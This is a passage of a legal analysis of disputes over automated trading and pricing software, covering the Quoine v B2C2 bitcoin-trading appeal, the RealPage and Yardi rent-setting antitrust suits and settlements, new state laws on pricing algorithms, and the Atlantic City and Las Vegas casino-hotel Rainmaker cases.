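In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges upheld the trial ruling on the contract. They agreed that the programmer's knowledge counts when a contract is made by a deterministic program, one that always produces the same output from the same input. But they also counted knowledge gained after the program was written, up to when the contract was made, and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. The law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* also notes this departure from the trial ruling. Without the change, a trader could have discovered a fault and left the program running to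 profit from it without that knowledge being counted.

The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. Critics of the trial ruling had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that somebody makes months later. The majority replied that he only needs to have had that type of mistake in mind, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets". Boonen did not, as he would have had to foresee a chain of events that began with Quoine's passwords and ended with forced purchases from an almost empty order book.

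The majority also ruled against Quoine because it saw no mistake about the price, which both programs had reached exactly as their designers intended. Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a mistake about the circumstances of a contract doesn't make the contract void. The judges considered Boonen's knowledge anyway, because they left open whether equity covers this broader kind of mistake. Since the rule about programmers was not the only ground for the result, later courts may find it slightly easier to depart from that rule.

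The courts left the amount of damages for a later stage. Thorley had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since the trades that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He proposed asking whether a reasonable trader, on learning what had happened, would have concluded that the trades could only be the result of a fundamental error. If so, he thought a court should be able to set them aside in equity, as long as this did not harm third parties.

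His best evidence was an email that Boonen sent to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown". B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades. The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted this way. Both readings are reasonable, since the email is good evidence that the trades were an obvious error and some evidence that Boonen had not set out to cause or exploit one.

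Mance objected that the test of the programmer's knowledge was almost impossible to meet. A programmer would have to foresee the particular breakdown or believe that every trade at the fallback price would be a mistake. Taken literally, the test would exclude even a programmer who expected nine out of ten such trades to be mistakes, since the tenth buyer might have a real reason to pay that price. The majority was concerned about certainty. Both sides had agreed to let programs trade for them without reserving a right to review the results, so the majority saw no reason to give them one afterwards.

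Speed is a practical problem for Mance's approach. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent a reversal, but they show how quickly a program can pass on the proceeds of an error.

Mance's test also works only for some legal questions. A court can use it to decide whether a bargain is too obviously mistaken to enforce, whatever the programmer was thinking, but not to establish spoofing or price-fixing, which depend on what somebody actually intended or agreed.

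### Three harder programs

Boonen was a nearly ideal witness for the rule about programmers because he had written the code, was a director of the company that used it, and could explain each figure. The rule fits other programs less well.

If Boonen had noticed the order book emptying on 16 April and left his software running in the hope of catching forced buyers, B2C2 would still have won under the trial ruling, because only his thoughts when he wrote the program in June 2016 would have mattered. Under the appeal ruling, what he learned later would also count, but that matters only if somebody was monitoring the program. B2C2's founders monitored trades only during business hours. A firm that watches its programs less will learn less that a court can hold against it, although judges treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Under Mance's test, the age of the program makes no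 difference.

A program may be written by a team in which one engineer sets the fallback price, another writes the limits on order size, and a third knows that the exchange buys automatically for customers who run short of collateral. Together they know enough to see that the program could profit from a breakdown, but none of them knows enough alone. The Singapore judges did not have to decide whether a court may combine their knowledge. Identifying the relevant knowledge is harder still if the trading firm bought the software, since the programmer may work for another company and never have heard of the exchange. Mance's test avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on finding the right programmer.

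A learning program, rather than a person, might have arrived at the price of 10 bitcoin after finding by trial and error that it earned the most by quoting very high prices whenever the order book was nearly empty. In that case, the programmer may never have thought about empty order books. A court could still ask what the staff knew once they saw the program doing this. If they never noticed, the court would have little knowledge to assess under the rule, but Mance's test would apply just as it did to B2C2.

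Both Singapore courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley expected the law to develop differently for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". The stronger reason for the rule is that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses, so a person had chosen what it would do. Determinism is an imperfect test of whether a person made that choice. A trained learning program can be set to give the same answer to the same input every time, even though no person chose that answer. A programmer can also add a random delay to handwritten rules without making their purpose any less clear.

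### Later cases and commentary

A more recent English case raised the reverse problem of whether somebody had deceived an automated system. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (Commercial Court, 2025), the Danish tax authority alleged that 4,170 false claims, worth about £1.4 billion, had misled it into refunding dividend tax. The authority had to prove that it had relied on false statements in the claims, but its employees had not assessed whether the statements were true.

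According to the law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), English law accepts that a computer system can "rely" on a statement if its designers built it on the assumption that the statement would be true. The Danish authority offered no evidence of such a design. Its system paid once somebody submitted a correctly completed form, and the judge dismissed the claim after a trial. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in March 2027. Examining the design may suit software written by a team better than looking for one programmer's knowledge, but a company must still be able to explain how its system works.

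The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examines the same difficulty in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper with a section on mental elements. The law firm Wiggin says that the paper warns of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does, and discusses how hard it can be to prove the knowledge that many claims require. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the paper also considers crimes that require knowledge or intent.

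In Singapore, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose state of mind counts when a non-deterministic AI makes a contract and no person is involved at the time, a question the judges left open. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons would apply the existing rule to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. If a smart contract's code caused a problem, a court would then have to ask what its programmer had in mind.

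## RealPage: inferring an agreement among landlords from the data they shared

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters who are suing the company say landlords were using the software to price more than four million US apartments by the end of 2022. The renters, the federal government and several states accuse RealPage and many large landlords of using it to fix rents. The renters' complaint describes no meeting where the landlords agreed on rents, so they have asked the court to infer an agreement from how the landlords used the software. Judges have so far ruled on whether such allegations are enough for a case to proceed, and nobody has proved them at trial.

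### People who agreed first and used software afterwards

Two earlier cases were simpler because someone had stated the plan. In 2013 David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the charge in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), he discussed the prices of certain posters with people at rival firms and agreed to fix them. They then chose pricing algorithms that would coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote the code for his company. The software was an ordinary commercial product that collected rivals' prices and applied the seller's pricing rule. The sellers kept exchanging information to check that the algorithms were working.

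The parties in this case reached their agreement in conversations and used the code only to carry it out. Topkins pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2015) put the sales involved at $575,000 and recommended a fine of $20,000. The department called the case its antitrust division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce.

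In the second case, the software also delivered the message. Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran a booking system that many travel agencies used on their websites. According to the 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency in August 2009, asking it to vote on lowering the maximum online discount. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent agencies a message saying that from 2 pm the system would reduce any discount above 3% to 3%, and that this would "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

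EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it covers firms that knowingly coordinate without promising each other anything. Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had coordinated in this way. Some agencies said they had never read Eturas's message about the discount cap. The Court of Justice held that an agency's silence could count as consent if the agency knew about the cap. Because the agencies were presumed innocent, proof that Eturas had sent the message was not enough to establish that knowledge. A court could infer it if other objective and consistent evidence supported the inference. An agency that knew could escape liability by objecting to Eturas, reporting the scheme to the authorities or regularly giving discounts above the cap.

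The Lithuanian court then held liable only the agencies that had known about the cap and not opposed it (Lawrance and Linsner, 2017, *Eturas*). Some agencies had admitted that they knew, which made the court's task easier.

RealPage's software recommends a different rent to each landlord for each apartment, without announcing a common rent. A court looking for an agreement among the landlords has to find something else that they knowingly accepted.

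### The software as the plaintiffs describe it

RealPage sells three main products for setting rents. It launched YieldStar in 2002, bought a competing product called LRO in 2017, and in 2020 added AI Revenue Management, which uses machine learning. In a ruling in *Platkin v. RealPage*, a suit by New Jersey's attorney general, Judge Arleo (2026) summarises how the state says the products work.

Landlords give RealPage information their rivals could not normally see, such as the rents in signed leases, discounts for new tenants, occupancy rates and the number of prospective tenants who visit each week. The software estimates supply and demand and calculates a range of market rents for each type of apartment. It never recommends a rent below the bottom of this range, which the complaint calls a "hard floor", but it often recommends rents above the top, which is only a "soft ceiling". As a result,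 landlords often leave apartments empty instead of lowering the rent.

New Jersey also accuses RealPage of pressing landlords to follow its recommendations. The state says the company trains landlords to charge the recommended rent at least 90% of the time and to turn on a feature that accepts every recommendation automatically. A landlord who leaves this feature off must explain in writing why they want to charge a different rent. A RealPage pricing adviser then contacts the landlord and, according to the complaint, accepts the explanation only in extreme cases such as a recent natural disaster. RealPage employees also pose as renters and phone properties to check what the staff tell them.

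RealPage denies this. In a response quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the company says that customers have "100% discretion to accept or reject" the recommendations and that the software recommends lower and unchanged rents as well as higher ones.

### How private data can change a rent

Suppose a landlord has ten empty apartments and is choosing between monthly rents of $1,800 and $2,100. The number of apartments the landlord can fill depends on whether nearby rivals keep their rents the same or cut them. The figures below are invented, and RealPage's real calculations are more complicated.

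| Rent | If rivals hold their rents | If rivals cut their rents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 10 let, $18,000 a month | 9 let, $16,200 a month | $17,100 |
| $2,100 | 9 let, $18,900 a month | 5 let, $10,500 a month | $14,700 |

A landlord who sees only advertised rents, and considers both outcomes equally likely, does better by charging $1,800. If *p* is the probability that rivals hold their rents, the higher rent pays more only when 18,900*p* + 10,500(1 − *p*) is greater than 18,000*p* + 16,200(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 86%. The fear that rivals will cut their rents keeps this landlord's rent down.

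Now the landlord's software gets the rivals' private data. If their buildings are almost full and they have just signed leases at high rents, they have little reason to cut, and the software recommends $2,100. But the data might instead show that they have many empty apartments, or that a rival advertising $2,100 gives new tenants a free month and so charges an average of $1,925 a month over a year. In that case a neutral forecast would support the lower rent. Better information can therefore raise or lower rents, which is central to the defence that the software merely improves forecasting.

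The result changes if the rivals use the same software. Suppose that demand is weak and every landlord has ten empty apartments. A neutral forecast would show each landlord that the others are likely to cut their rents. But if the software never recommends less than $2,000, and the landlords nearly always follow it, few of them will cut to $1,800. Each landlord can then safely charge $2,100. The software correctly predicts that rivals will hold their rents, partly because it has recommended that they do so. On this account, the floor and the pressure to comply do more to raise rents than the accuracy of the forecast does.

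### The Tennessee ruling of December 2023

Renters' suits from around the country went to Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, who refused to dismiss the main complaint in *In re RealPage* (2023). Each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage, which was direct evidence of separate agreements between the hub (RealPage) and the spokes (the landlords). The parties disputed whether there was also a rim, an agreement among the landlords themselves.

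The renters also thought they had direct evidence of an agreement among the landlords. In a case study on RealPage's website, an executive at one landlord, ECI, had said that "we are all technically competitors" but that the software "helps us to work together". Crenshaw considered this significant but did not accept it as direct evidence, because a reader still has to infer that working together meant fixing prices.

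He then looked for parallel conduct. The renters offered graphs of landlords' rents in nine cities, but he found them unconvincing because rents had risen both before and after the alleged conspiracy began in 2016 and would probably have risen in a competitive market too. He was more persuaded by the allegation that RealPage's customers had abandoned landlords' traditional policy of keeping buildings full, known as "heads in beds", and switched to raising rents even if more apartments stayed empty. According to the renters' statistical analysis, vacancy rates explained 83% of the variation in rents in part of Atlanta between 2011 and 2016, but only 19.3% from 2016 to 2022.

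For Crenshaw, the "most persuasive evidence" of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage required the same from rivals and would use all of it to recommend rents to everyone. He reasoned that no landlord would want its confidential data used to set its rivals' rents unless it got the benefit of their data in return. The landlords had good reason to know about the exchange, because RealPage kept a "peer list" for each property, naming the competitors whose data it used, and landlords could ask it to add particular rivals. This knowledge played a similar role to an agency's awareness of the message in Eturas.

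Crenshaw also quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the FTC, who suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

#### What the data can and can't prove

The exchange is good evidence that the landlords agreed to pool their data, but weaker evidence that they agreed to charge what the software recommended. A landlord might hand over its figures only because RealPage requires them from anyone who wants its forecasts, and intend to use those forecasts however it likes. So the renters also need the evidence about compliance, such as the advisers' pressure to accept recommendations and the high rate at which landlords accepted them.

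The change of strategy is open to a similar objection. Crenshaw gave weight to the argument that raising rents while apartments stood empty would hurt a landlord unless its rivals did the same. But the renters' own complaint, quoting the head of Camden Property Trust, describes a Camden property that adopted YieldStar in 2006. More tenants left, but the property's revenue grew by over 7% in the first year. If a landlord could profit from this strategy ten years before the alleged conspiracy, others may have adopted it independently. The landlords pointed out that several statements about the new strategy dated from before 2016. Crenshaw replied that conspirators need not all join at once.

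Crenshaw seems to have considered the difference between sharing data and fixing rents when he chose the legal standard. Courts usually treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal "per se", whatever its effects. He instead applied the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiffs must show that the arrangement harmed competition in a particular market. The renters alleged that landlords departed from the recommendations up to 20% of the time, and their complaint did not say that anyone could expel or punish those who did. Crenshaw also noted that courts hesitate to condemn new business practices before economists have studied them.

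The landlords relied on the guitar case, but Crenshaw distinguished it because Guitar Center could pressure the manufacturers, who needed it to sell their guitars. Landlords did not need RealPage to find tenants, and RealPage had attracted them by promising that they would "outperform the market". Crenshaw also distinguished a suit over Las Vegas hotel prices, because that complaint left it unclear whether the software used rivals' confidential data.

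### Yardi: an allegation that did not survive discovery

Renters have made similar accusations against Yardi Systems, a competitor of RealPage. In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik of the federal court in Seattle refused to dismiss their claims in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*. Unlike Crenshaw, he accepted that the renters had plausibly alleged a per se violation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024), he found it plausible that the defendants had shown they intended to join a scheme to raise rents.

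The Justice Department (2024) had filed a statement in the case because it considered the treatment of algorithms in price-fixing to be of "tremendous practical importance". It argued that competitors may not agree to start from a shared pricing formula, even if each can depart from the result. On that view, how often landlords override the software matters much less. Under the per se standard, the renters also don't have to prove that rents went up. In March 2026 the court dropped ten property managers from other states because it lacked jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Law, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026).

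Yardi did better in California's Alameda County Superior Court, which granted it summary judgment in *Mach v. Yardi Systems* in 2025. Discovery had shown that Yardi's software did not use other landlords' confidential data to recommend a rent, and without pooled data the renters' theory of an agreement failed.

The two rulings are compatible, because Lasnik had to assume that the renters' description of the software was true, while the Alameda court could check it. Experts can establish whether a program uses rivals' data without deciding what anyone intended. The use of that data is therefore a more dependable basis for a lawsuit than a landlord's reasons for buying the software, but a case based on it can fail quickly once somebody examines the program.

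### Kentucky and New Jersey

Two states have also got past the first stage against RealPage. Vickers (2026) reports in *Kentucky AG beats RealPage, landlords' motion to dismiss US antitrust claims* that a federal court in Kentucky allowed that state's claims of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy to proceed in February 2026. Law360's *Coleman v. RealPage, Inc. et al* records that Kentucky had argued it had direct evidence of the conspiracy.

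In March, Arleo ruled in New Jersey that RealPage and most of the landlords must face the state's antitrust claims because the complaint describes all but one of the landlords as having largely given up their own pricing decisions (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). Arleo dismissed some of the claims under state law.

The exception is presumably AvalonBay, whose contract barred RealPage from sharing its confidential data with other landlords or using theirs to calculate its rents. New Jersey calls this restriction nominal. It alleges that AvalonBay exchanged confidential information with other landlords at meetings of the software's users, and helped propose changes to the algorithm so that it would not recommend lower rents in conditions like the COVID-19 pandemic. If the state can prove that landlords jointly asked for such a change, the request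 will be much better evidence of their purpose than the data exchange, because it would show what they wanted the software to do, as Coscia's instructions to his programmer did.

New Jersey's complaint also alleges that landlords who repeatedly override the recommendations lose access to the software, which fills a gap Crenshaw had noticed in the renters' case. The defendants disputed only in a footnote that the alleged conspiracy would be illegal per se, and Arleo held that this was not enough to raise the point.

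### A settlement about design

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024. On 24 November 2025 the department and the company proposed a settlement that leaves open whether anybody fixed rents. Its main terms, as set out by the Justice Department and by Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, govern how the software works:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may use the landlord's own data and public information, but not rivals' private data.
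- RealPage may train its models on rivals' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease.
- New models may not break down that private data by any area smaller than the whole country. Three existing models may continue to use state and regional variables.
- Landlords must be able to configure and override automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting its recommendations.
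- No feature may favour increases by default, for instance by making it easier to raise a rent than to lower it.

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential information and stop discussing pricing strategies at meetings about the software. It must help the government in its case against landlords and accept a court-appointed monitor. The monitor will serve for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). The settlement needs the approval of a federal court in North Carolina, which must allow time for public comment and then decide whether the terms are in the public interest.

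The parties agreed that the judgment would not be evidence or an admission on any question of fact or law. The monitor has to find out whether the software's calculation used last month's leases at a rival building, but not why a landlord signed up. Landlords get the same software whether they hoped to raise rents across the city or only wanted a better forecast.

The terms match the parts of the worked example fairly closely. The ban on live private data denies the landlord inside knowledge of what rivals are about to do, and the rules on automatic acceptance and price increases make it less certain that rivals will hold their rents. The 12-month limit reflects the usual length of a lease, so by the time RealPage can use a rent for training, the tenant has normally renewed or left.

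Critics think the settlement is too lenient, and one told Common Dreams that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". One possible weakness is that a model can still learn from old private data how far rents can rise before tenants leave, and then give similar advice to many competing landlords. The geographic limits should make such advice less precise for any one city, but they don't rule it out.

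#### The renters' settlements

The renters have settled with many of the landlords. In October 2025 Crenshaw gave preliminary approval to 26 settlements totaling $141.8 million, according to Patterson Belknap. These landlords also agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for use in competitors' pricing, to stop using the versions of the software that rely on such data, and to provide documents and witnesses. RealPage had not settled with the renters by January 2026.

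In July 2026 Crenshaw ruled that four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents, because the private settlements had already dealt with the residents' claims. Law360's *In re RealPage* lists this ruling along with an agreement by LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, to pay nine states $7 million. PYMNTS's *Kentucky Settles Antitrust Claims Against Greystar in RealPage Rent-Setting Case* (2026) reports that Greystar, another large landlord, settled with Kentucky the same month. Each settlement makes it less likely that a jury will decide what these landlords had agreed to.

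### State laws on pricing software

Some states have changed the law so that plaintiffs depend less on inferring an agreement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. It applies to all industries and to both public and private data.

California's AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which still requires an agreement. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing another person to adopt the recommended price, and a plaintiff can rely on this second rule without proving that competitors agreed. The statute does not define coercion, so it is unclear whether pressure like that attributed to RealPage's advisers would count. AB 325 also makes it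 easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, because plaintiffs do not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2025, applies only to residential rents. It targets software with a "coordinating function", which collects data such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them with an algorithm and recommends rents. The law treats a landlord who sets rents by such recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard, as having made an illegal agreement. A court must still consider what the landlord knew about the software, but it does not have to find that they meant to fix prices with anyone. As Albertson and colleagues note, the law covers public as well as private data, so it could prohibit software that the federal settlement allows.

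Multifamily Dive describes the law as the first statewide ban of its kind, after similar bans in cities including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Seattle. RealPage sued to block it in November 2025, arguing that restricting software's recommendations violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. New Jersey followed in July 2026 with a narrower ban, covering software that recommends rents by analysing private data from competing landlords, according to The Jersey Vindicator's *New Jersey bans AI powered rent setting software used by landlords* (2026).

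The New York approach is easier to enforce than section 1, but it may also prohibit useful software. A program that analyzes publicly advertised rents and often recommends cutting them could still have a coordinating function. New Jersey's version avoids this problem by focusing on the private data that Crenshaw found so telling.

### Did the software raise rents?

The plaintiffs' estimates of overcharges are a poor guide because they have not yet been tested at trial. Student-housing renters estimated that properties using YieldStar in four cities had overcharged by an average of 10.9% in one month. Crenshaw dismissed their separate complaint, even though he found an agreement plausible. RealPage advertises that landlords can increase their revenue by 2% to 7%, but revenue can grow without higher rents if a building has fewer empty apartments.

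The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tried to separate better forecasting from coordination in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They found that buildings with pricing software responded more strongly to the market. When demand was high, these buildings charged more and had more empty apartments than comparable buildings without the software. In a downturn, they charged less and had fewer empty apartments. This supports the forecasting defence, because software that only pushed rents up would not have lowered them in a downturn.

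But Calder-Wang and Kim also tested whether landlords who used the same software set rents the way independent competitors would. They found that coordination fit the data better, and estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month for renters in buildings that used pricing algorithms. Both estimates depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed independently, so the large difference between them is not very surprising.

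The software may well have both forecast demand more accurately and weakened competition. Evidence of these effects matters most under the rule of reason, where RealPage could try to justify the software by showing that better forecasts helped competition. The renters could answer that the software did not need rivals' private data to produce those forecasts. The federal settlement would test that answer in practice, because RealPage would have to recommend rents without any current private data from competing landlords.

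## The casino-hotel cases: one pricing program and two appeals courts

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued casino-hotels for setting room rates with the same software, Rainmaker. Trial judges dismissed both cases. The Las Vegas guests appealed to the Ninth Circuit and lost in August 2025, but in July 2026 the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City case proceed. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm past a motion to dismiss. Neither court had evidence about how Rainmaker works, only the guests' allegations. As in the 2023 RealPage ruling, it was very important whether the plaintiffs had alleged that the software used rivals' private data.

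Cendyn, which sells technology to hotels, acquired Rainmaker in 2019. The main program, GuestRev, continuously collects a hotel's prices and occupancy and recommends room rates at least once a day. On "autopilot," it also loads those rates into the hotel's own system. A hotel can charge a different rate, but only employees with special permission can override a recommendation.

### Las Vegas: the claim the guests dropped

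The Las Vegas guests sued the operators of hotels on the Strip, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island. They alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its recommendations, which would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They also alleged that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised prices, even if the hotels had no agreement among themselves. A Nevada court rejected the claims in two rulings, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025).

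On appeal the guests abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim, so the judges had to assume that each hotel had chosen the software independently. The remaining claim concerned the software licences. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, Judge Bea (2025) accepted that a licence is an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also requires a restraint of trade in the market where the plaintiffs say they were harmed, and he found that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms on the Strip.

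One reason was that the licences did not change the hotels' incentives. Bea imagined a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. The hotels might all start selling a later check-out, and might all charge more, but each would still want to win the others' customers. The other reason was that the licences did not require a hotel to charge the recommended rate or stop it from using other software. Bea contrasted this with a contract in which a manufacturer sets the minimum price a shop may charge, which directly limits how the shop can compete.

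The guests wanted the court to examine the licences under the rule of reason because prices had risen after the hotels signed them. Bea thought that reasoning would have no limit, since a hotel that hired someone to paint its dining room and later raised its rates might have to defend those rates in court.

If the hotels had agreed with one another to follow the recommendations, their freedom to ignore them would not have protected the hotels. In 1960 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a California car dealers' association because the dealers had agreed to use a price list as a starting point, even though none of them had to follow it. Bea distinguished that case because the guests were no longer alleging any agreement among the hotels.

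He also wrote in a footnote that the analysis "might change" if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. In another footnote, he declined to decide whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives an outside company binding control of its prices.

In October 2025, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*). The ruling stood, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026. The Supreme Court turns down most such requests, and a refusal doesn't mean it agrees with the ruling.

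### Atlantic City: two readings of one complaint

The Atlantic City guests accuse six casino-hotels and Cendyn of fixing room rates since June 2018. Unlike the Las Vegas guests, they kept their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal. Judge Karen Williams had dismissed it in September 2024, largely because she did not think they had clearly alleged any pooling of private data.

The guests had written that the program analyses each hotel's private data "along with" the same type of data from its competitors, and uses this information to generate each hotel's rates. Williams found the wording evasive, writing that the guests had gone to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply that the program pooled the data without ever unambiguously alleging it (quoted by the lawyers Kully and Kadoura, 2026, in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*). A program can process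 many clients' data without pooling it. A payroll company, for example, runs every client's data through the same program, but one client's salaries don't affect what another client pays.

The Third Circuit read the same sentences as an allegation that the hotels' data influenced one another's rates. It also cited other passages, including one in which the guests allege that Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the program, they would gain access to one another's current private data through a shared algorithm. That passage is hard to reconcile with Williams's reading. A judge must also resolve doubts in the plaintiffs' favour at this stage, so the Third Circuit was probably right about what the guests had alleged, whether or not the allegation is true.

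The judges also disagreed about timing. The hotels had started using Rainmaker products at various points between 2004 and 2018, and Williams thought decisions spread over 14 years could not count as parallel conduct. The hotels cited an earlier case in which the Third Circuit had found no sign of a conspiracy among lenders that cut off a company at different times. The Third Circuit answered that those lenders had not acted alike, since some refused the company credit while others gave it more. The hotels, by contrast, were allegedly all using the program continuously from mid-2018. On this view, the parallel conduct is the continued use of the program, so when each hotel signed up matters much less. The court added that software changes over time and that collusion may only become possible once enough competitors supply their data.

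This is a reasonable answer, but a hotel that had used the program for years before 2018 presumably had its own reasons for buying it. The guests will need evidence that such a hotel later came to rely on its rivals also using it.

### Following the recommendations

The guests allege that the Atlantic City hotels accepted about 90% of the recommended rates and that Cendyn discouraged overrides. Staff were supposed to override a rate only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

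The hotels replied that they had kept the final say over their prices, which nobody disputes. The Third Circuit said this did not defeat the claim, because competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they don't always stick to the agreement. The court said the 90% rate and the obstacles to overriding the software supported the inference that the hotels had agreed to charge what it recommended. It added that the claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely charged something else.

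Bea had given a similar figure much less weight. The Las Vegas guests took the 90% from Cendyn's marketing, which described its customers in general, and he observed that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or wants to save effort. He was not deciding whether the hotels had agreed with one another, but his point applies to that question too. Drivers who trust their satellite navigation may follow nearly all of its directions without any agreement among them. Where the program loads its rates automatically, a recommendation may count as accepted only because nobody changed it.

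The remaining 10%, where staff overrode the recommended rate, could be more informative. If discovery produces a log of these overrides, experts can check whether staff usually raised or lowered the rate, and whether they left high rates in place on nights when many rooms were empty. If a hotel kept following recommendations that lost it guests, that would suggest collusion more than satisfaction with the software.

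Cendyn's scoring of overrides is evidence of what Cendyn wanted, but weaker evidence against the hotels. A manager may welcome a score that stops junior staff from second-guessing the program. The scoring would be stronger evidence against the hotels if each knew that Cendyn was scoring its rivals too, because each could then expect its rivals to hold their rates.

### Higher rates and emptier rooms

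The guests used figures from New Jersey's gambling regulators to show that most of the hotels raised their rates while selling fewer rooms. By 2019 the increases ranged from about $15 at Bally's to $60 at Tropicana. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% and their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, although general inflation would account for part of that increase. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was the exception. Its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

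A new competitor could explain why the other hotels had more empty rooms, but it should have pushed their prices down. The Third Circuit also thought that casino-hotels had a special reason to cut room prices, since guests who book a room tend to gamble there. In 2019, gambling brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City, and rooms about 19%.

The invented figures below show how this works for a 1,000-room hotel that earns $100 a night from gambling for each room it fills. The hotel is considering cutting its room rate from $150 to $130.

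| Choice | Rooms filled | Room revenue | Gambling income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep $150, and rivals do too | 800 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Cut to $130, and rivals keep $150 | 900 | $117,000 | $90,000 | $207,000 |
| Cut to $130, and rivals follow | 820 | $106,600 | $82,000 | $188,600 |

A hotel without a casino would lose $3,000 a night by cutting its rate, even if its rivals did nothing, while the casino-hotel would gain $7,000. So when several casino-hotels with empty rooms all refuse to cut their rates, they appear to be acting against their own interests, which is a plus factor. The Third Circuit said it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

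As the last row of the table shows, if rivals would match the cut within a day, the hotel loses $11,400 a night by cutting. It is better off keeping its rate at $150, even without an agreement with its rivals. That would only be tacit collusion. The court acknowledged earlier in its opinion that firms in a concentrated market often avoid undercutting each other for this reason. It considered casinos different because each guest is worth more to them, but that also gives their rivals more reason to match a cut.

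The change in the hotels' behaviour is better evidence than the high rates themselves. The guests allege that for years the hotels sold rooms at "significantly reduced" rates to attract gamblers. If fear of retaliation kept rates up in 2019, it should also have done so in 2015. The guests attribute the apparent change to the software, which they say gave each hotel confidence that the others would not undercut it. A more innocent explanation is that each hotel learned from better forecasts that its discounts had been too generous. The Las Vegas guests had complained of the same change in strategy, and Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel's decision to pursue profit instead of full rooms.

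### Motive and talk of price wars

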